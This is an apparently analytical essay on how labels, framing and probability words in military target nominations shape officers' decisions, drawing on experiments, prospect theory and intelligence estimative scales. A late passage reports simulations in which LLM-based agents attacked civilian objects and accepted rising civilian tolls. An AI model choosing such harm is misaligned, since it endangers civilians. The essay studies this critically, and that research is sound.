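About 61% of friendly fire incidents in the 1991 Gulf War happened between ground forces, according to DVIDS's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties*. One remedy is a device on the weapon that sends a signal to whatever the soldier is aiming at. If the target carries a working transponder, the transponder replies and the soldier learns that the target is friendly. Otherwise, the device reports "unknown".

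"Unknown" is accurate but easy to misread as "enemy". It covers enemies, civilians and friends whose equipment has failed, and the mix depends on who is nearby. Suppose a soldier checks 80 friends and 20 enemies, and one friendly transponder in ten is broken. The device reports all 20 enemies and 8 of the friends as "unknown", so 29% of those replies come from friends. With 95 friends, 5 enemies and the same failure rate, the share would be about two-thirds. The calculation leaves out civilians, who carry no transponder and always come back as "unknown".

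In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested how people rely on such a device in a simulated combat task. Participants who knew how reliable the device was adjusted their reliance on it more appropriately than those who did not. In 2011, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson compared ways of displaying that reliability and found that people did better when one symbol showed both the reliability and the target's identity than when they had to look in two places. This suggests attaching the uncertainty in a target nomination to the label instead of putting it in a separate field, though a symbol designed for a soldier who must fire at once may not suit an officer reading a file.

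*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* measured how often people rely on an automated aid too much or too little. In the experiment, 91 college students looked at 226 slides of terrain around Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. Some had help from an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. The rate of misuse, or relying on the aid when they should not have, was 0.27. The rate of disuse, or neglecting it when it would have helped, was 0.13. Misuse was more common than disuse at all three levels of accuracy. However, the students had no comrades at risk and did not have to decide whether to shoot anyone.

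Tests on soldiers with real weapons are rare and small. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) describes live-fire exercises in which 12 military police soldiers wore goggles that let through different amounts of light. The reliability of their identification system did not significantly affect how many threats they missed, but a test with only 12 soldiers could easily have failed to detect a sizeable effect.

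The opposite mistake, rejecting a correct machine, has had far worse consequences. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it because they believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was approaching.

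If that account is right, people's false label for the aircraft outweighed correct information from the machine. The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, so the crew had reasons to expect an attack whatever anyone called the aircraft. The disaster suggests that a correct label on a screen may not override what frightened people already believe, but we can't tell from it how much the word "F-14" contributed.

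### Who gives the advice

The largest experiment on a military targeting system tests whether soldiers trust a machine as much as a colleague. *Black Box Warfare*, published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, reports experiments on 2,015 Israeli personnel. The experiments used a close replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and Shereshevsky cites them against the fear of automation bias. Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler described the planned research in *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, where they explained that participants would judge intelligence about a target that came from either an AI system or human analysts.

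Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from people rather than AI, and Shereshevsky reports that this preference was especially strong when the strike would cause high collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. The abstract that Schneier reproduces describes this added information as "explainable AI" and attributes more thoughtful evaluation of the system's recommendations to it.

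This experiment varied the adviser and did not compare "operative" with "unidentified adult man", so it cannot show how either phrase affects a decision. It does show that military personnel can respond to the description of where information came from as well as to the information itself. The effect of added detail is also encouraging for defenders of procedure, because people who can see the grounds for a recommendation seem to depend less on who made it. They might depend less on its label for the same reason, but nobody has tested this.

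The researchers found no automation bias, but they compared trust in a machine with trust in human analysts, so officers could defer too much to both and still show no bias towards the machine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only half of the proposed strikes were justified, and that officers approved 80% of the strikes proposed by analysts and 70% of those proposed by the system. The officers would look averse to the algorithm while approving many strikes they should have refused. To detect this, researchers need cases with a known right answer.

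Kahn and colleagues used a task with correct answers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, used the wings and tail of aircraft to judge whether they were friendly or enemy. After some practice, each cadet classified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. An adviser then usually offered an opinion, and the cadet could keep the first answer or change it. The adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst that either had "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and its advice could be right or wrong.

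The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. These people were also aged 25 or under and had attended university. The fairest comparison covers the easier aircraft, which participants could identify for themselves, and only the cases in which the AI gave wrong advice. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the estimated chance of following the bad advice was 8.3% for a cadet and 18.2% for a member of the public. (The article's headline figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower because they also count trials in which the AI was right.)

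Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when it was not (4.6%), while the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference to the cadets. The researchers had chosen right and wrong advice independently of the testing description, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate. The cadets' response seemed reasonable given the description, but it shows that a label suggesting quality can influence careful people even when it is unfounded.

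Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain why cadets did better, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets also started with more skill, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. The public's score was barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores accounts for some of this difference, but five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill.

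Their finding on excessive distrust is less secure. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and they conclude that both groups showed algorithm aversion. But these figures are based on 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, which is about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice. The percentages therefore probably include people who had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed, which is not a sign of distrust. The true rate of aversion could be much lower.

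The adviser at West Point gave a label of a kind by calling each aircraft friendly or enemy. The researchers varied who or what gave the advice and how well tested it was, but they did not report whether people accepted "enemy" more readily than "friendly", the comparison most relevant to wording. Like the Israeli experiment, the West Point study is direct evidence about military judgment with software and only indirect evidence about category labels.

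### Labels on the screen itself

Only the Australian simulations tested the labels themselves with future officers. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 cadets from the Australian Defence Force Academy to act as gunners controlling a weapon from a shelter 500 metres away. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. In some, a stranger carrying a rifle or a camera came out of a cabin and approached a friendly soldier. In others, a man or woman with a gun or a phone walked past. The rules allowed cadets to fire only after they had positively identified hostile intent.

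Some clips had boxes and labels like those object-recognition software draws on a video feed, and others had none. The labels could be correct or incorrect. The researchers varied the labeling along with features such as clothing and the object in the stranger's hand, then tested which of these affected whether cadets made the right decision. The labels made no statistically significant difference in any of the analyses.

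The object the stranger carried did sway the cadets' decisions. Converted into percentages, the estimates for the sharper version of the cabin clips imply that cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when he carried a rifle but only about 29% of the time when he carried a camera, which means most of them shot the man with the camera. An accurate label could have helped most in these clips, yet correct labels did not measurably improve the cadets' decisions.

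Two features of the experiment make it risky to conclude that labels have no effect. With 81 participants, the estimates are imprecise. In the sharper cabin clips, the coefficient for a correct label was 0.00 with a standard error of 0.21, so the data are compatible with effects of up to about 0.4 in either direction, enough to multiply or divide the odds of a correct decision by about 1.5. The researchers also measured how often cadets decided correctly, not how often they fired. If the presence of labels made cadets readier to fire at everybody, they would make more mistakes when people held cameras and fewer when people held rifles, and these changes could cancel out.

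Dobos and colleagues suggest two reasons why the cadets might have ignored the labels. The researchers had warned participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to disregard them altogether. People may also trust their own eyes more than unfamiliar software, particularly when a life is at stake. Both reasons would matter in practice. An army could give officers the same warning about its classifiers, but if they responded by ignoring correct labels as well, the warning would protect against bad labels while making the software less useful.

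Differences between the two experiments could explain why the Australian result seems to contradict Taylor's. Taylor's officers heard the word "gun" before they saw the man, and they had only an instant to interpret a sudden movement. The Australian cadets saw the label and the man together and had up to 20 seconds. If a label works mainly by shaping how people interpret what they see next, as the photograph experiments suggest, it should have more influence when it comes first. Researchers could test this by showing the Australian clips again and giving half of the cadets the label a few seconds before the picture.

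A target nomination usually presents the label first, as in Taylor's study. An officer who then opens the video may interpret an ordinary visit to a building as a meeting, and so could begin the required checks with an expectation already formed. An officer who reads only the summary has even less protection than Taylor's officers, who could at least see the phone.

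## Whether stressing the threat or the civilian risk changes the choice

An officer who accepts the label "operative" still has to decide whether killing the man is worth the harm it may cause. A nomination can emphasize the attack a strike might prevent or the civilians it might kill. Psychologists have studied similar choices for more than four decades, mostly with students, invented diseases and small sums of money. Their experiments leave little doubt that wording can reverse a choice, but provide much less evidence about which way it would push someone deciding on a strike.

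### Gains, losses and 600 lives

The usual explanation is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky first published in 1979. In the older theory of expected utility, people judge an option by the situation it would leave them in. In prospect theory, they judge it by how much better or worse that situation is than a reference point, such as their current situation or what they had expected. Wording can move this reference point and so change how people judge the same option.

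Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the theory's formulas from people's choices. A gain of size x has the value

v(x) = x^0.88

and a loss of the same size has the value

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88

Because the exponent is below 1, each additional unit counts for a little less than the one before. In the formula, saving 600 lives is worth about 2.6 times as much as saving 200, rather than three times as much. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, so a loss weighs more than twice as heavily as an equal gain.

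Another formula turns a stated probability, p, into the weight that people give it:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

Here c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. People give small probabilities too much weight and larger ones too little. For losses, a 5% chance counts as about 11%, and a two-thirds chance as about 56%.

These numbers are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles of up to $400. Applying them to deaths illustrates how the theory works but does not measure how people value lives.

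In the best-known test of framing, participants read that a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One group chooses between a program that saves 200 people and a program with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group chooses between the same programs, described by how many people will die. Under the first, 400 people will die, and under the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

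| Description | Sure program | Gamble | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | 0.336 × 600^0.88 ≈ 94 | Sure program |
| Lives lost | −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439 | 0.564 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) ≈ −353 | Gamble |

This reversal comes from the exponent, which makes the first 400 deaths count for more per person than the last 200, so a chance of avoiding all 600 deaths looks attractive. In the bottom row, the low weight on the two-thirds chance adds to the gamble's appeal. Loss aversion does not cause the reversal, since its factor of 2.25 multiplies both programs in that row.

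### How large the effect is

In Tversky and Kahneman's test in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), 72% of the 152 people who read about lives saved chose the sure program. Among those who read the same outcomes worded as deaths, 22% chose it and 78% chose the gamble.

Later studies found a smaller gap. Across more than 40 similar experiments combined in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023), 63% of participants chose the sure option when they read about gains and 41% when they read about losses. Michael DeKay and colleagues reported a difference of about 26 percentage points in 2022, after varying the number at risk, the probabilities, the layout and whether the text concerned people, animals, crops or money. If officers' choices resemble those in the disease problem at all, the shift is therefore more likely to be 20 or 25 points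 than the original 50.

Selective publication does not seem to explain the effect. The Many Labs project, in which laboratories repeated the same experiments and pooled every result, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic found an effect of about the same size.

Kühberger found no consistent link between people's thinking styles and how strongly framing affects them, so an army could not easily select officers who are immune to it. Circumstances may matter more. In the studies he reviews, the effect tends to grow under time pressure and shrink when researchers make people deliberate. This is a concern for urgent nominations, which also get the least review.

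### A strike has no sure option

The disease problem offers a choice between a certain result and a gamble with the same average result. Commanders rarely face such a choice. In the invented record, if the officer approves the strike, two bystanders will die, and there is a 3 in 10 chance that the man is a civilian too. If the officer waits, the man may turn out to be harmless or may kill people next week. To predict the officer's choice using prospect theory, we would first have to settle which option has the more predictable result and what the officer is comparing the options with.

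Suppose waiting carries a 46% chance of an attack that kills five people. Excluding any operative's death, striking kills two people with probability 0.7 or three with probability 0.3, an average of 2.3. Waiting leads to five deaths or none, which also averages 2.3. Striking is "safer" here only in that its death toll varies less.

An officer who has just read "two bystanders at risk" may compare both options with a day on which nobody dies, so that every death is a loss. An officer who has read about the threat may already expect the attack and its five deaths, so that any lower toll counts as lives saved. The table gives the scores for each starting point. (Where an option has two possible non-zero results, the 1992 theory applies w to the probability of the more extreme one and gives the other the remaining weight.)

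| What the officer compares with | Strike | Wait | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | −4.72 | −3.98 | Wait |
| Five people die | +2.26 | +1.82 | Strike |

This matches what critics of threat language expect, but only because of the assumed numbers. Suppose instead that not bombing the man means sending soldiers to arrest him, and that two or three of them would die, with the same probabilities as before. Suppose also that the strike has a 46% chance of hitting a family of five and would otherwise kill no civilians. The two options' scores then swap, and an officer who compares outcomes with zero deaths should prefer the strike. In this case, stressing the harm would make a strike *more* likely.

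The result also depends on how rare the danger is. If waiting carries a 23% chance of ten deaths, it still leads to 2.3 deaths on average. But in the original version, with two bystanders, the theory narrowly favours the strike even when the officer counts every death as a loss (−4.72 for the strike, −4.77 for waiting), because it gives the 23% chance too much weight. If the officer expects the ten deaths, the theory favours the strike more clearly, so changing the wording no longer changes the choice. Real people may not choose as the theory predicts here. Kühberger and colleagues checked its predictions for low probabilities against the disease-type experiments and found no sign that the usual effect reversed.

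Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged in 1992 that they had no formal theory of framing. Their formulas show what follows from a given reference point, but not which reference point a reader will adopt. A researcher who picked the reference point after seeing what officers chose could explain almost any result, so a fair test would have to specify it in advance. The scores also do not show whether a strike is lawful. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support systems may already be turning the judgment of proportionality into a calculation.

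Wording can also change which option looks safe. "200 people will be saved" sounds certain, but each of the 600 people has a one-in-three chance of survival under either program. Kühberger (2021), in *Risky choice framing by experience*, concludes that the sure program seems sure only because its description leaves out the risk. "Strike removes threat" also sounds like a guaranteed gain, but it omits the 3 in 10 chance that the man posed no threat as an operative. If officers read the phrase as a guaranteed gain, the theory would predict more approvals, but no experiment has yet tested how they read it.

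Fuzzy-trace theory, which Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd proposed, offers another explanation for the disease results, without formulas. In this theory, people reduce numbers to a simple gist. They then prefer "some people will be saved" to "some or none will be saved", but prefer "some or none will die" to "some people will die". By the same reasoning, an officer might reduce the harm wording to "people will die if we strike, and perhaps nobody will if we wait", which would favour waiting whatever the exact probabilities. The theories make the same predictions for the disease problem but could make different ones for a strike. Kühberger describes a recent comparison of four models in which most people's choices fitted a mixture of them.

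### Describing one number positively or negatively

Attribute framing fits the nomination's probability statement better than the disease problem does, because it needs neither a gamble nor a sure option. In the standard example, from Irwin Levin's research, people rate ground beef more highly when the label gives the share of lean meat than when it gives the share of fat. The usual explanation is that "lean" brings pleasant associations to mind and "fat" unpleasant ones.

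Kühberger thinks the evidence for attribute framing is positive but thinner than the evidence from the disease problem. Two of the findings he reports are relevant to nominations. First, people who taste a product as well as read about it respond less to its description, or not at all. An officer who has watched the video might likewise depend less on the wording than one who has seen only the summary. Second, in a combined analysis of 25 studies on food, positive wording improved people's attitudes by a large 0.82 standard deviations but raised their intentions to buy by only 0.05.

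Describing the same choice in positive or negative terms can change people's moral judgments. McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations when different people read each version. The analysis also found signs that studies showing no effect had gone unpublished, so the true effect is probably smaller.

Goal framing, such as writing "without a strike the threat remains" instead of "a strike removes the threat", gives less cause for concern. Most of the research is on persuasive messages, many about health, and the meta-analyses Kühberger cites found effects of about 0.10 or no statistically significant effect. Rewording the benefit of acting as the harm of not acting may therefore change very little.

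### A military text in two wordings

A 2025 experiment in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society studied attribute framing in a setting closer to a target nomination. The researchers recruited 274 undergraduates at a large university in the southern United States and gave each of them one of two invented military problems. In one, a task force has found "Phantom", the leader of a network whose bombs kill 100 civilians a year, in a building where civilians also live. In the other, soldiers must deal with explosives in a village.

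Half of the students read dense military jargon, with abbreviations such as "HVT" for high-value target. The rest read a version that an AI tool had rewritten in simpler language. An assessment then gave the operation either a 50% likelihood of success or a 50% likelihood of failure. The students rated how desirable the action was, answered comprehension questions, reported how much mental effort the task took, and said yes or no to military action.

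| Comparison | Average desirability | Effect on the yes-or-no choice |
|---|---|---|
| "50% success" against "50% failure" | 6.43 against 5.88 | None detected |
| AI-simplified text against jargon | 6.48 against 5.74 | None detected |

Positive wording made the operation seem more desirable by about 0.3 standard deviations. Simplifying the text had a larger estimated effect, about 0.4, although an army might consider it a harmless way to help busy readers. Students who read the simpler text did not score measurably higher on understanding, so better comprehension does not obviously explain why they liked the operation more.

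However, the result on simplification has a serious weakness. Students in the AI group read both the jargon and the simplified version, while the others read only the jargon. The AI group may have rated the operation more highly because they had read about it twice. The published results on mental effort are also inconsistent, because the AI group's average scores are higher but the discussion describes its workload as lower. Neither problem affects the comparison between "success" and "failure", which is simpler and agrees with earlier research.

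Framing had no detectable effect on the choice, which resembles the food studies, where wording changed attitudes more than intentions. But a yes-or-no answer carries less information than a rating, and each half of the sample had only about 137 people, so a real difference of 10 percentage points in approval of the action could easily have gone undetected. A shift of that size would matter a great deal to an army that considers hundreds of nominations.

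The experiment's two versions described the mission's prospects in terms of "success" or "failure", and both had civilians in the building, so it also did not compare stressing a threat with stressing a danger to civilians. It is direct evidence about the wording of military text, though the participants were students who would never have to give the order. It is evidence only by analogy about phrases such as "strike removes threat" and "two bystanders at risk".

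Two studies suggest that officers may not answer as students do. In a 2006 study, Alex Mintz, Steven Redd and Arnold Vedlitz gave students and military officers the same counter-terrorism problem and found that the groups used information differently and made different choices. In 2011, Thorvald Hærem and colleagues reported that the officers they studied were more willing to take risks than prospect theory predicts, including when the problem described the outcomes as gains. If other officers are similarly willing to take risks, describing outcomes as gains may make them cautious to a lesser extent than it does students.

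Their choices can still depend on wording, because a group can take more risks than students in both versions of a problem and still take more in one version than in the other. Experience with risky decisions does not reliably prevent this either. Tversky and Kahneman cite research on oil executives whose choices followed the theory's main pattern for gains and losses, though the large sums at stake were hypothetical.

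### Whether the two descriptions really mean the same

Psychologists have often treated the disease result as proof of irrationality, because the two descriptions give the same numbers. David Mandel objects that readers may not take the descriptions to mean the same thing. They may read "200 people will be saved" as *at least* 200, so that more may survive, and "400 people will die" as at least 400, so that more may die. Someone who reads the numbers this way has a good reason to prefer the sure program in the first version and reject it in the second.

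In an experiment published in 2014, Mandel set the problem in a war-torn region with 600 people at risk and asked 147 participants what they had taken the number to mean. Sixty-four percent chose "at least" and 30% chose "exactly". The framing effect appeared among those who took it to mean "at least" but not among those who took it to mean "exactly". In another of his experiments, adding the word "exactly" to the text removed the effect.

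In December 2013, after Mandel's results had appeared online, the research methods blog Data Colada repeated that test with a larger sample and still found the effect with "exactly" in the text. So the "at least" reading may contribute to the effect but does not seem to explain all of it.

DeKay (2024) reached a similar conclusion. In the usual disease problem, one version describes the sure program only by the number of people saved and the other only by the number who die, so the two versions contain different information. DeKay wrote nine descriptions in terms of gains and nine in terms of losses, which can be paired in 81 ways. A researcher could change the size of the effect, and even its direction, by choosing the pair. Yet the effect remained in many of the nine pairs whose descriptions contained matching information. The pattern was the same in samples of 906, 521 and 1,697 people.

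Both findings affect how to read the two summaries of the invented record. An officer may well read "two bystanders at risk" as "at least two", which would be sensible because a camera cannot count people behind a wall. The summaries are also badly mismatched, since only one mentions the bystanders. Supplying both halves of each fact would reduce the mismatch but also change what officers know.

### Why the author's choice of words can be evidence

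Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that readers can reasonably treat two logically equivalent descriptions differently, because people do not choose their words at random. Someone who calls a glass "half empty" has probably seen it fuller, and someone who reports that 200 people were saved probably thinks that 200 is better than anyone had expected. Sher and McKenzie use the term "information leakage" for what a description conveys about the speaker's expectations or preferences beyond its literal content.

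Small words can also shift the emphasis. Linda Moxey and Anthony Sanford observed that "a few passengers were killed" leads readers to think about the dead, whereas "few passengers were killed" leads them to think about the survivors. An analyst who sees two civilians near a target could make that number seem to favour a strike by writing "few civilians nearby", or to count against one by writing "a few civilians nearby".

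An officer who reacts to such hints isn't necessarily making a mistake. Suppose an analyst chooses between "operative" and "suspected operative", and uses the firmer term for 80% of the men who really are operatives and 40% of those who are not. The word "operative" then doubles the odds that a man is one, so a 70% probability rises to about 82%. The officer has learned something about the man, provided the analyst saw evidence beyond the score.

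*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* points out that people can break a rule of consistency in a contrived experiment and still decide well in ordinary life. For a nomination, this argument depends on whether the wording follows the evidence. At Uruzgan, the controller wanted "enough to engage" before the crew had described anyone. The crew's later choice of words was a better clue to what they hoped to do than to what they had seen.

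### When software chooses the words

The wording of a fixed template adds no evidence about a particular man. If the template prints "operative" beside every man whose score exceeds a threshold, an officer who raises the probability from 70% to 82% because of that word is counting the score twice. The wording reflects only what the form's designers wanted readers to notice.

Sher and McKenzie's argument also suggests that choosing between two descriptions at random would make them truly equivalent. If a computer randomly chose whether a file read "70% likely to be an operative" or "30% likely to be a civilian", and officers knew this, they could infer nothing from the choice. Any remaining difference in approvals would be hard to defend as a sensible reading of the author's intentions. The Pentagon could run this test on training files at little expense.

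A language model fits neither case neatly. It learns from human writing, so its wording may be informative in the same way, with firmer words where the file contains stronger evidence. But its wording also depends on its instructions and, in most systems, partly on chance. An instruction to "summarise the case for this target" steers the model towards threat language before it has read anything about the man. The officer usually cannot see the instruction, and the paragraph is equally fluent whether its wording comes from the evidence, the instruction or chance.

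Armed forces are already giving language models work of this kind. Delaporte (2026), in *Conversational AI as a Cognitive Accelerator*, traces how Maven Smart System grew from image analysis into a platform where staff query databases in ordinary language and quickly get proposed courses of action. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, lists other American programmes, including Thunderforge, which is meant to draft plans and orders. Neither source gives the wording of an actual nomination, so outsiders cannot tell from them how often the models stress the threat or the civilian harm.

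An army could test this without waiting for a strike by giving a model the same record 100 times and counting how often the summary omits the bystanders. It could then keep the instructions fixed and weaken the evidence, for example by removing the phone call. If "operative" became "unidentified adult man", the label would carry some information about the record. If the label changed only when the instructions did, officers should not infer anything from it.

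Framing could also affect the model, which ranks targets using text written by analysts or other software, and so change the order of the list before any officer sees it. Gaurav Suri and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, responded to differently framed choices much as people do. That model is now several generations out of date, and later ones may recognise the disease problem from repeated exposure in training. A model that passes that test might still treat two unfamiliar descriptions of a strike differently. No published test appears to have given a current model the same nomination in threat and harm wording.

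Drinkall's experiment comes closest to testing this, although he varied the models and the setting, not the description of a target. In 90 simulated crises, agents built on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose military actions over several turns. All three models attacked civilian objects in some of the simulations. LLaMA 3.1 made an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 made 0.90. The agents also accepted more harm as a crisis went on. The average simulated civilian toll of their actions rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

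These models are older, publicly available and not adapted for military use, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how the Pentagon's own systems behave. Still, if models differ this much in the harm they accept, they may also differ in how they describe it. An army that replaced one model with another could then change the tone of every nomination without anyone deciding to. The rise in accepted harm may also mean that a model's drafts depend on what came earlier in the same session, in which case two officers could receive different accounts of the same man.

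Somebody would have to keep the drafts and compare them to notice such changes. Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect the people who use them. A former senior military official told the outlet that the pace and urgency of deployment might be the reason. The same official said that about two weeks into a conflict, staff have worked through their prepared list of targets and commanders begin to demand new ones. At that point, instructions to a drafting model are most likely to stress the threat, and officers have the least time to ask what the summary left out.

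## How words for probability are read in intelligence and target nominations

In "military-age male, likely operative", only the word "likely" signals doubt. An officer reading it has to guess how much doubt the writer meant. American intelligence officials discovered in 1951 that such guesses can differ widely.

In March 1951, a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by the US intelligence agencies, warned that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent of the CIA what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planning chief was startled, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds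 they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to assign numbers to the words. They began with eleven phrases, but these drew finer distinctions than the evidence behind most estimates could justify. They then started from the numbers and settled on five bands: "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). People in the field now call such terms by the title of Kent's essay.

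Kent kept "possible" off the scale and reserved it for things that were neither certain nor out of the question and whose odds nobody could estimate. But photo interpreters of the time called a building a "possible" factory when they thought a factory was its most likely use. The Predator pilot at Uruzgan used the word for any call his crew was unsure of. A listener could not have known which of these meanings he intended. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's companion article to Kent's, describes a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

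### The official scales

Kent gave up on getting his chart into every estimate, but governments eventually adopted the idea. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets out seven probability bands in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) also has seven.

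| US terms | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
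| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The British scale leaves gaps between its bands, which avoids disputes over whether 79% is "likely" or "highly likely". It also has no term for exactly 50%. The British and American scales differ most just below 50%. An American analyst should call a 42% chance that a man is a civilian "unlikely", while a British analyst should call it a "realistic possibility". Allies who share a nomination could easily mistake these for different findings.

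NATO uses five bands. If the score of 0.70 in the invented record is calibrated, the man is a "likely" or "probable" operative on all of these scales.

| Scale | 70% chance he is an operative | 30% chance he is a civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Kent | Probable (63–87%) | Probably not (20–40%) |
| United States | Likely, probable (55–80%) | Unlikely, improbable (20–45%) |
| Britain | Likely or probable (55–75%) | Unlikely (25–35%) |
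| NATO | Likely (60–90%) | Unlikely (10–40%) |

The wording in the last column makes it hard to warn an officer about the risk. In official vocabulary, "3 in 10 chance he is a civilian" becomes "he is unlikely to be a civilian", which sounds like reassurance rather than a warning. Kent wrote in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, yet "improbable" makes it sound much more remote than the writer intends. He thought analysts could get around this by adding a few words.

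Men in the same band can also differ in how likely they are to be operatives. Under the American scale, calibrated scores of 0.56 and 0.79 both become "likely", but 44 of every 100 men scored 0.56 would not be operatives, compared with 21 of every 100 scored 0.79.

Near the middle of the scale, words can exaggerate a disagreement instead. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was there at 60%, while other analysts settled on 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". In the terms of the 2015 directive, the first estimate would be "likely" and the second "unlikely". Because Obama sent a team rather than a missile, someone could check who was in the building.

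### What readers take the words to mean

An official scale helps only if readers know it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report writers had meant. The researchers varied how participants could find the probability ranges in Directive 203.

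| How the sentence appeared | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% | 59% |
| Word, with a link to the full table | 39% | 64% |
| Word, with a pop-up showing the range | 40% | 65% |
| Word, with the range in brackets after it | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half the people who were given a link or a pop-up to the definitions ever used it. An army that puts a glossary in a manual or behind a button should therefore expect many officers to rely on their own understanding of the word.

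The overlap figures make the disagreement look worse than it was. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, point out that this measure penalises readers for being precise. If the official range is 40–60% and a reader answers 45–55%, the overlap is only 50%, even though the reader has understood the term. On a measure without this flaw, agreement was higher for every format, and brackets still helped.

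Readers also disagreed more about "unlikely" than about "likely". Across all four formats, their best estimates averaged 73% for "likely", with a standard deviation of 13 points, and 29% for "unlikely", with a standard deviation of 21. If the answers roughly followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of readers placed "likely" between 60% and 86% and "unlikely" between 8% and 50%. Two officers who read that a man is "unlikely to be a civilian" may therefore disagree more about the danger than two who read that he is a "likely operative".

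Mandel and Irwin then tested whether readers need the words at all. They gave 1,202 participants from Canada and the United States an invented forecast of whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive (or die). Some read only the word "likely" or "unlikely", some read the word followed by NATO's probability range for it, and the rest read only the range. Among participants who had seen the full NATO table beforehand, 40% of those who read the word alone gave a best estimate inside the official range. The figure was 69% for those who read the range, whether or not the word came with it.

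More than a third of the people who read only a word, whether "likely" or "unlikely", answered between 49% and 51%. Some may not have known how to turn the word into a number. But the forecast was about half of the civilians, and some readers may have confused that half with the probability, so the experiment probably overstates how often people read "likely" as a 50% chance. Giving a range in numbers did not prevent every misreading, since about three in ten people who saw one gave a best estimate outside it.

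Adding a word to a number can make people misjudge a probability by more. Mandel and Irwin cite a 2016 experiment by Peter Knapp and colleagues in which people read about the side effects of a cancer treatment. They overestimated the risk when they read "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated it by far more when the word "common" was added.

### Whether analysts do better

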